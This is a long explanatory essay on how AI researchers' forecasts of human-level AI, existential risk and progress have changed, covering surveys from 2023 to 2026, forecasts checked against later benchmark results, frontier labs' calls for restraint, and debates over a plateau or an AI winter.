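Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He told *Scientific American*, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answers to those could support alarming conclusions. He wanted careful analysis of each risk instead of guesses. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

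Dietterich was right about one of the main questions, in which respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist and then divide 100% between outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, thinks the risk from HLMI is 5%, but the survey would record 10%. However, in a second set of questions, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or something similar, without assuming HLMI. The medians were again 5% or 10%, so the assumption does not explain the headline result.

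His complaint about emphasis is harder to settle. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents saw questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before any mention of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads it, told Scientific American that somebody should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. But people who have never considered extinction may answer 5% just because they are asked for a number. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites, people could name their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Both results can be true, since someone can give a catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about other things.

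Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, some of whom support campaigns about existential risk. AI Impacts replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so it had little reason to please any funder. It adds that it would make no sense to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias for the funders' sake. This argument about motives is reasonable, but a better safeguard is that the questions and anonymised answers are public, which allowed Adamczewski to reanalyse the 2023 data.

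None of this criticism applies directly to the HLMI dates. Whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities matters more for those dates, and in 2023 it still doubled the expected wait.

### Fifty-six years between two dates

The most serious problem is the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, when the dates were 2042 and 2098. The two dates should be nearly the same, and the people who run the survey still don't know why they aren't.

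Besides the definitions, Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the HLMI and FAOL questions in the 2023 questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other difference is the question order that Adamczewski pointed out. Just before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have distorted their answers toward late dates, or careful thought about "every task" might have led them to the same dates anyway.

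AI Impacts lists first among its survey's weaknesses that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". In its defence, it says that it asks in several ways and publishes all the answers. Depending on the wording, those answers point to either the middle of this century or the end of it. The direction of change since 2022 is more trustworthy. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and a constant effect of wording cannot explain a shift that appears under both wordings.

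### Researchers at the frontier labs

The survey recruits people who have published at the six venues, where frontier labs have been publishing less. According to Portfolio, the 2024 report acknowledges that researchers at these companies are probably under-represented. These researchers have seen unreleased models and know what their employers plan to build next. Their careers, and often shares they own, also depend on the technology's success.

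Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth. If the two groups differ in the same way about HLMI, a survey that included lab researchers in proportion to their numbers would have given a date earlier than 2042. Sarma and colleagues warn of a bias in the other direction, since surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. People who think the field has little future may have left it or never joined, so a survey of conference authors would miss them.

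## 2025–2026: what researchers say now, and how their forecasts have fared

Between 2024 and 2026, several teams asked researchers whether they expected today's methods to reach HLMI, what worried them about AI, and whether they could discuss it at work. We can't learn these things from the date a researcher gives for HLMI. By the autumn of 2026, some recent forecasts could also be checked against what had happened.

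### Three-quarters doubt that scaling is enough

In March 2025 the AAAI, whose Fellows Etzioni had polled in 2016, published a long report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), Francesca Rossi, the outgoing president, chaired a panel of 24 experienced researchers who had worked on the report since summer 2024, and 475 researchers answered a survey. In a result that made the news, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

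"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so the doubt is broad, but it concerns only scaling. Someone who expects a decisive new idea next year could give the same answer as someone who thinks AGI is centuries away. The result resembles the one from 2022, when only 17% of language researchers agreed that scaling existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field. The two questions differ, but there is no sign that most researchers had adopted de Freitas's view after ChatGPT and its successors appeared.

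Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gave the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, which may be wrong, because respondents could choose which of the 17 topics to answer questions about. In the report, AAAI (2025), only 31% of them, about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other machines with bodies. Alan Mackworth, who chaired that chapter, warns that they selected themselves. If the chapter on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% comes from about 150 people with a particular interest in the subject. The full sample was also lopsided. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% of respondents worked in North America and 67% in universities, so the frontier labs can't have had much influence on the result.

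Rodney Brooks chaired the chapter on public perceptions of AI, and 79% of the people who answered its questions said that those perceptions did not match reality. Brooks told Gizmodo that large parts of the public debate accepted the hype as accurate. Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, told the same reporter that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems because perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. The 79% could include people who held either view. But 90% of respondents also thought the mismatch was hindering research, and about three-quarters of those said that hype was driving the direction of research, so most respondents probably agreed with Brooks.

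Researchers remained cautious about AI even as they doubted scaling. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report and had been calling for precaution since 2014, criticised "the vast investments in scaling" in remarks to *New Scientist* that TechSpot reprints. Asked to choose, 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. However, that option is hard to object to, and choosing it does not commit anyone to slowing down.

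### What 4,260 researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey, run by a group at University College London. The paper appeared a year after the AAAI report, but its answers are older, collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out when the first results came out that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

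O'Donovan's group emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large online archive since 2020. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, from 4.3% of the people they invited, which is why AI Impacts gives the survey's response rate as 4%.

Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. O'Donovan's group did not define AGI or mention a date. Someone who expects AGI in the 23rd century could agree with the statement, and someone who gives it a 70% chance in the next ten years could reasonably disagree.

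The group also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. The most common were deliberate misuse by criminals and others (11%), incorrect or inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). About 5% named hype and 3% existential risk. Another 4% worried about keeping AI in line with human values or under human control, which many people would count as part of existential risk.

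Researchers' worries varied with their beliefs about AGI. Among those who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Existential risk and control were named by 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. But the second group was also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Company researchers named hype more often than university researchers did (7% versus 4%), although companies have more to gain from it.

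O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come mainly from the way people use it. This goes a little beyond the answers, because someone who most fears a criminal with a very capable AI system may well expect that system to surpass people. The question also doesn't measure how much effort researchers think society should devote to dangers other than the one that worries them most.

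### What researchers can say in a lab and in a university

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Field and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

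The interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, covered AI systems that do AI research and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI until the process no longer needs people. Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to systems that could run whole research projects. The academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished in some way between carrying out research and choosing what to research, and they often expected choosing to be harder for machines.

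People at the labs attributed their confidence to experience. One recalled that colleagues had raised similar objections two and four years earlier, and that these had "just turned out to be false". More sceptical participants pointed out that the labs answer to investors and have an incentive to overpromise. Some lab researchers also acknowledged that firm believers tend to leave universities for the labs, which would produce a divide even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind.

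The interviews also show that the old reticence survived in universities. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher had the impression that academics could not discuss it for fear of losing funding, whereas the researcher's own managers encouraged such discussions. One professor called scepticism a "cultural thing" in academia, where people who do not criticise seem not to know enough. That professor was not a sceptic, however, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

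Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. These proportions are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field's group had invited 182 people. They found seven of their participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through recommendations and contacts at an AI safety training programme. They also sought out people who disagreed, but researchers who never think about the subject were unlikely to be invited and had little reason to accept.

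Participants who agreed about the danger differed on how to guard against it. Some supported "red lines", limits that would set off a strong response from governments or developers. Others objected that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, may no longer measure the danger it was meant to prevent. Several of them preferred rules requiring companies to disclose how far they had automated their own research.

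### LEAP's date, and the condition attached to it

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly about world politics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

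Most of these experts were not AI researchers as the earlier surveys defined them. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, while 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

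Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated when. The median expert gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The condition is easy to lose in a headline. Take an expert who gave exactly the median answers.

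| By | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 80%. This expert does not think AGI is more likely than not by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises steadily between those dates. The earlier surveys of researchers mostly reported the year in which the overall probability reaches 50%, so 2057 is a fairer comparison with their results than 2050.

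Both dates are later than 2042, the HLMI date from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, although LEAP's definition looks easier to meet. It excludes physical work, allows machines to remain worse than people at some tasks, and allows them to cost more. The dates may be later because economists and policy analysts expect slower progress than machine-learning researchers do, or because respondents again paid little attention to definitions.

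The question also requires panelists to forecast other people's opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 if they think colleagues will take five years to admit it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute previously made an error in how it treated a similarly framed question in *Introducing LEAP*, and revised the report after readers pointed it out.

LEAP's main advantage over the other surveys is that it can show individual people changing their minds. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists forecast how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06. The share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These are modest changes for nine months in which the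 models improved a great deal, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

### Why the answers need not conflict

Three-quarters of the AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would be enough to produce AGI, half of O'Donovan's respondents called AGI inevitable, and the median LEAP expert put it at 80% likely this century. Someone could hold all three views if they expected researchers to find whatever is missing within a few decades.

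A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers expect AGI much sooner. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results in Romanian. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody who thought AGI already existed was among that 52%, at least 18% of respondents expected both a breakthrough and AGI within five years.

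This poll is much weaker evidence than the other surveys. The 22% who said AGI existed were 23 of 103 respondents. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower, and this sample was not random. An online poll about the dangers of AI, in a month when those dangers were constantly in the news, may well have attracted people with strong opinions. That also makes it weak evidence that most researchers want to restrain development, although 39% of respondents favoured slowing work on the most advanced systems and another 16% favoured a temporary pause.

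Careful definitions would not remove all the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues argue that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report and people checked it, but the interviews support this point. Lab researchers and academics heard the same definitions from the same interviewer and still disagreed about the path ahead.

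### The people in the race ask for restraint

In the AAAI's report, Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon briefly explain researchers' reticence. After several AI winters, they write, the field "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. They think LLMs have since turned some of this speculation into practical questions. They also note that a good number of leading academics have broken with the old norm, for example by signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

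By September 2026 the loudest calls for restraint came from inside the frontier labs. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers say they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on everyone. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped what is at stake. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who has warned about the dangers of AI, announced that he was leaving. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, so his departure cost him money.

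On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, it made three proposals: independent evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can warn of a danger, but only the other two proposals, which depend on competitors and governments, would directly slow companies down.

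In 2014 and 2015 the best-known warnings came from Musk and Hawking, who did not do AI research, while researchers such as Ng and LeCun played them down. Now some prominent researchers give warnings too. Amodei worked on the 2020 scaling laws before he co-founded Anthropic, and Pachocki helped build OpenAI Five, the program Chollet had used as an example of skill without general intelligence. Both now depend on the commercial success of the technology they warn about. Pachocki has described automating scientific discovery as one of OpenAI's main priorities, with a plan to build automated researchers that would improve AI further, which many of his colleagues would call the most dangerous step.

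It is therefore hard to know how much weight to give these statements. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so its leaders can sincerely want a slowdown and still keep going. But a limit on every company would also benefit whichever one was ahead when it took effect. The suspicion that such warnings are advertising is more plausible for the heads of companies than it was for Hinton. When people lose something by speaking, as Coxon did, their statements are better evidence of what they believe.

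More than 20 researchers discussed the same danger in more measured language in a paper that the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on in September. The paper considered how quickly AI might progress if it automated its own development. It said that some tentative extrapolations pointed to AI carrying out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. The researchers said they had little confidence in that date, but twelve years earlier most researchers would have avoided naming one.

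### Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI

The problem of defining AGI returned that month, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The dispute centred on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's 2019 test, which puts a system into small, unfamiliar environments where it has to work out what to do. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage long stretches of work.

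OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived", in which Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

The gap between the two scores raises Chollet's old question of how much of a performance comes from the system and how much from its developers. Features that manage a model's work could be an acceptable general aid, like a notebook for a human test-taker, or they could do some of the organising that the test was meant to measure. Even the lower score is a large improvement since March, when ARC Prize released the test and the best models scored below 1%. A person can accept that progress and still say that Astra is not AGI, because a system might handle unfamiliar puzzles well and be unable to do most jobs.

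### Recent forecasts and what happened

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues complained that AGI forecasters had almost no past forecasts to be judged by. A few months later, some forecasts could be judged, though they concerned tests and revenues rather than AGI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of them with the outcomes. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and has been a member of the LEAP panel since August 2025, includes his own forecasts, about half of which underestimated progress.

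| What was forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | Median LEAP expert, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd, for LEAP | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
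| Length of software task that the best model completes 80% of the time | Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast failed most quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 equalled the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached shortly after the panelists answered. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out in a comment that this part of the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so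 GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, so the institute's conclusion does not depend on GPT-5.2's result alone.

The third row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. When LEAP asked for forecasts on 20 April, the record at 80% success was an hour and a half. It doubled on 8 May, before the survey closed, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert's forecast for December was still slightly higher than the new record, but more than seven months of the year remained.

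Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, a low score tends to grow by the same multiple each time, such as from 2% to 4%, 8% and then 16%, until unsolved problems start to run out. It's natural to add two points each time instead, but this makes forecasts a little too low at first (6% rather than 8%) and far too low later.

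Superforecasters did worst of the groups of specialists and forecasters in Todd's comparison. Their skill comes largely from questions about politics, where it is usually right to assume slow change. They may have adjusted by the spring of 2026. Asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

Any comparison made this early is biased towards finding that forecasters underestimated progress. If someone forecasts a test score for December 2026, the forecast can be shown to be too low by October, but not yet too high. Likewise, a forecast of AGI in 2050 can be proved too late at any time before then, but cannot be proved too early for decades. The forecasts in the table are still informative, because so many were wrong in the same direction and by so much. But they mostly concern tests with right answers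 that a computer can check, where AI has progressed fastest, and Todd chose which ones to discuss. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that the optimists were right.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The largest apparent error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in about 2054. The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which an American institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them.

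In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Todd wrote in late October that the solution seemed to be correct but that nobody had formally validated it, which could take several years. If it is validated, the median forecast will have been 28 years too late.

The forecast was strange even when researchers made it. Respondents to the same survey expected machines to do every task better than people (HLMI) in 2042, but to take another 12 years to solve a famous problem. They probably thought about the two questions separately, as they had with tasks and occupations. The forecasts could still be consistent, because people might not solve the problem either, and a machine could surpass every mathematician and still fail.

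Few others expected it. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He assumed a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and having a new mathematical insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

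In October OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results it had not put into a form a computer can check. Still, a proof is far easier to check than most claims about AI, because mathematicians can work through it line by line, whatever they think of the company that published it.

### Where the slower forecasts did better

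Forecasts about the economy have been much more accurate than those about tests. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on total output or employment by late 2026, and there were none. This fits Brooks's argument about slow deployment. But most forecasters slightly underestimated adoption. They expected workers to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

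The heads of AI companies expected progress too soon, but their error was smaller than that of everyone else, who expected it too late. Todd estimates that what company heads expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Their forecasts were still a better guide than the median expert's for someone planning a year ahead. But if the same ratio held over longer periods, AGI forecast for five years' time could arrive anywhere between five and 15 years from now.

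Some forecasters moved their dates later while the test scores rose. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an especially fast route to very powerful AI. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, three researchers at the group behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

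Forecasters on the website Metaculus also moved their date for "weakly general AI" later, and in July 2026 they put it at August 2028. This may be partly because the question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, on which DeepMind's program scored close to zero in 2015.

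## Will the boom end in another AI winter? The arguments in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 the Nasdaq-100, a share index dominated by technology companies, briefly stood 20% below the record it had set on 6 October, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Shares in companies that build or finance AI data centres had fallen much further, and economists were arguing over whether an AI bubble was bursting. "AI winter" properly means a collapse of research funding rather than a fall in share prices, though people also use the term for a plateau in what models can do and for a deliberate slowdown.

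### Four events that can happen separately

Airliners have flown at roughly the same speed since the 1960s, yet air travel has grown enormously. AI use could likewise keep growing even if models stopped improving tomorrow. Companies could spend years finding uses for the models they already have, and revenue might rise throughout that time.

Share prices can also collapse while a technology keeps improving. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and more than half of the listed internet companies had failed by 2004. The Indian Express' *Could the AI bubble burst?* (2026) points out that the fibre-optic cables laid during the boom remained, and that the glut of bandwidth made internet services cheaper, which helped companies like Amazon. Jan Vašík, a Czech fund manager quoted in Euro.cz's *AI boom může skončit tvrdým pádem* (2026), explains that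 if an investment is expected to pay for itself in five years but takes seven, an excellent one becomes mediocre and a mediocre one loses money, even though the technology is just as good.

If the AI boom ended in a crash, the equipment left behind would not stay useful for as long as the equipment from the internet boom did. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its servers to last six years. The buildings and power connections would remain useful much longer than the chips.

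Research funding can collapse without a fall in share prices, as it did in Britain after the Lighthill report, when there was hardly an AI industry to invest in. Researchers can also choose to slow down. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They agreed on safety rules the following year and then resumed the experiments, and their field flourished.

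### The disappointing models of 2024 and 2025

The current argument about a plateau began on 9 November 2024, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had plateaued. The scaling laws of 2020 described pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Sam Altman replied on X that "there is no wall".

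OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, explained that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times more computation for pre-training. GPT-4 had used about 70 times more than GPT-3, by outside estimates. A smaller improvement was therefore to be expected, because the scaling laws had always predicted modest gains from enormous increases in computation. The reports were good evidence that additional spending on pre-training was becoming poor value, but much weaker evidence that the scaling laws had stopped holding.

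GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, disappointed people for other reasons. Altman had compared it to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Many users found it colder than the model it replaced and not obviously cleverer. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between its fast and slow versions also made it seem worse than it was. Gary Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so its reception was not evidence of what a larger model would do. GPT-5 was also far better than GPT-4 on most tests, but users had already seen much of that improvement in the models OpenAI released in between.

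Much of it came from a method that OpenAI had introduced with a model called o1, two months before the November reports. Developers give a trained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its working at length, a program checks the answer, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make the kinds of working that led to right answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that DeepMind had used for Atari games. The model also does better when it writes more before answering, so developers can improve its performance by using more computation each time it answers, which engineers call inference-time computation.

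Both camps were partly right. Pre-training alone no longer gave the large gains that people had become used to, as Sutskever had said, but progress continued, as the optimists had predicted. Marcus had argued in 2022 that making models larger would not be enough, and the laboratories did need another method. However, that method worked on the same kind of neural network and did not need the hand-written symbols he had recommended.

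### What five sceptics argued, and whether they changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever between September and November 2025. All three doubted that existing methods would be enough, for partly different reasons.

Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* had encouraged many supporters of scaling, thought LLMs were a dead end. He argued that a model trained on text learns to predict what a person would say next, not what will happen next in the world. In his view, it has no goal of its own and does not keep learning once people start to use it. He expected systems that learn continually from experience to overtake LLMs, which would be another example of his lesson. Reasoning training partly answers his complaint, because the model learns from the results of its attempts, but that learning still stops when training ends. Sutton is not known to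 have withdrawn the argument, and it was never a forecast that AI as a whole would stall.

Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, mainly because AI agents could not remember what they learned on the job or use a computer reliably. He had recently written a small chatbot program and found coding agents of little help with it. That experience was out of date by January 2026, when he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. This change does not imply a new date for AGI, since the agents' lack of lasting memory was a separate objection.

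In an interview, Sutskever described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. A model can score well on hard programming tests and then reintroduce a bug it has just fixed. Three days after the interview appeared, he added on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, so people who cited him as predicting a plateau were mistaken. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He also had a commercial interest in new ideas, because the company he had founded after leaving OpenAI could not outspend its rivals on computation.

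Yann LeCun has changed his position the least. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to build world models like those in his 2022 plan. In September 2026, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*, he still called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made the most detailed case for a slowdown in a series of essays on AI and computation. A model learns much less per unit of computation in reasoning training than in pre-training. In pre-training it gets a signal from every word, while in reasoning training it may write thousands of words and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated from charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improved their scores about as much as letting them do 100 times more thinking per question.

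Laboratories could afford such a poor rate of return at first because this training was a tiny part of their budgets. When it takes 1% of the budget, making it ten times larger raises total spending by only 9%. When it takes half, the same increase makes total spending 5.5 times as large. Ord argued that the laboratories had nearly used up the cheap increases, and that having models think for longer would not solve the problem because it adds a cost every time they are used.

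In a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so it is too early to judge his forecast. The weakest part of his argument is its reliance on charts for two early models. Researchers may have since found ways to learn more from each attempt, and laboratories don't publish enough for outsiders to check.

### Whether progress had slowed by autumn 2026

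Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model, adjusting for the estimated difficulty of each test. Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. The best score was 142 in December 2024 (the full version of o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), so it rose about 12 points a year up to GPT-5 and 16 after it. People who thought progress was a little slow in the summer of 2025 may have been right, but it sped up afterwards.

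| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.6 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

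The METR figures in the table are for tasks that a model completes half the time, while LEAP's forecasts use tasks completed 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time for task length of about three months since 2024 and more than six months since 2019. METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Other estimates from 2026, including Anthropic's, put the doubling time at about four months.

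None of these measures can show how close AGI is. Points on Epoch's index have no natural meaning, and nobody knows how many points separate Astra from a machine that can do every job. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work, and an employee who failed half of them would soon lose their job. METR also has too few very long tasks to measure the best models, so its latest value is only a lower limit and can't show whether the trend continued after the spring of 2026.

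ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of François Chollet's grid puzzles. Once developers know the format, they can train a model on similar puzzles, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model can handle something new than it was when the set was released. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 partly to deal with this, but Astra's score on it depended heavily on the software around the model.

The tests also reveal little about cost. If a laboratory gets a higher score by letting its model think for ten times longer, the chart shows progress even though each answer costs ten times more. Ord's objection therefore still partly holds despite the rising scores. But these measures rule out the plateau that people announced in November 2024, since nearly two years later the best models were improving at least as fast as before.

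### How the largest companies pay for the boom

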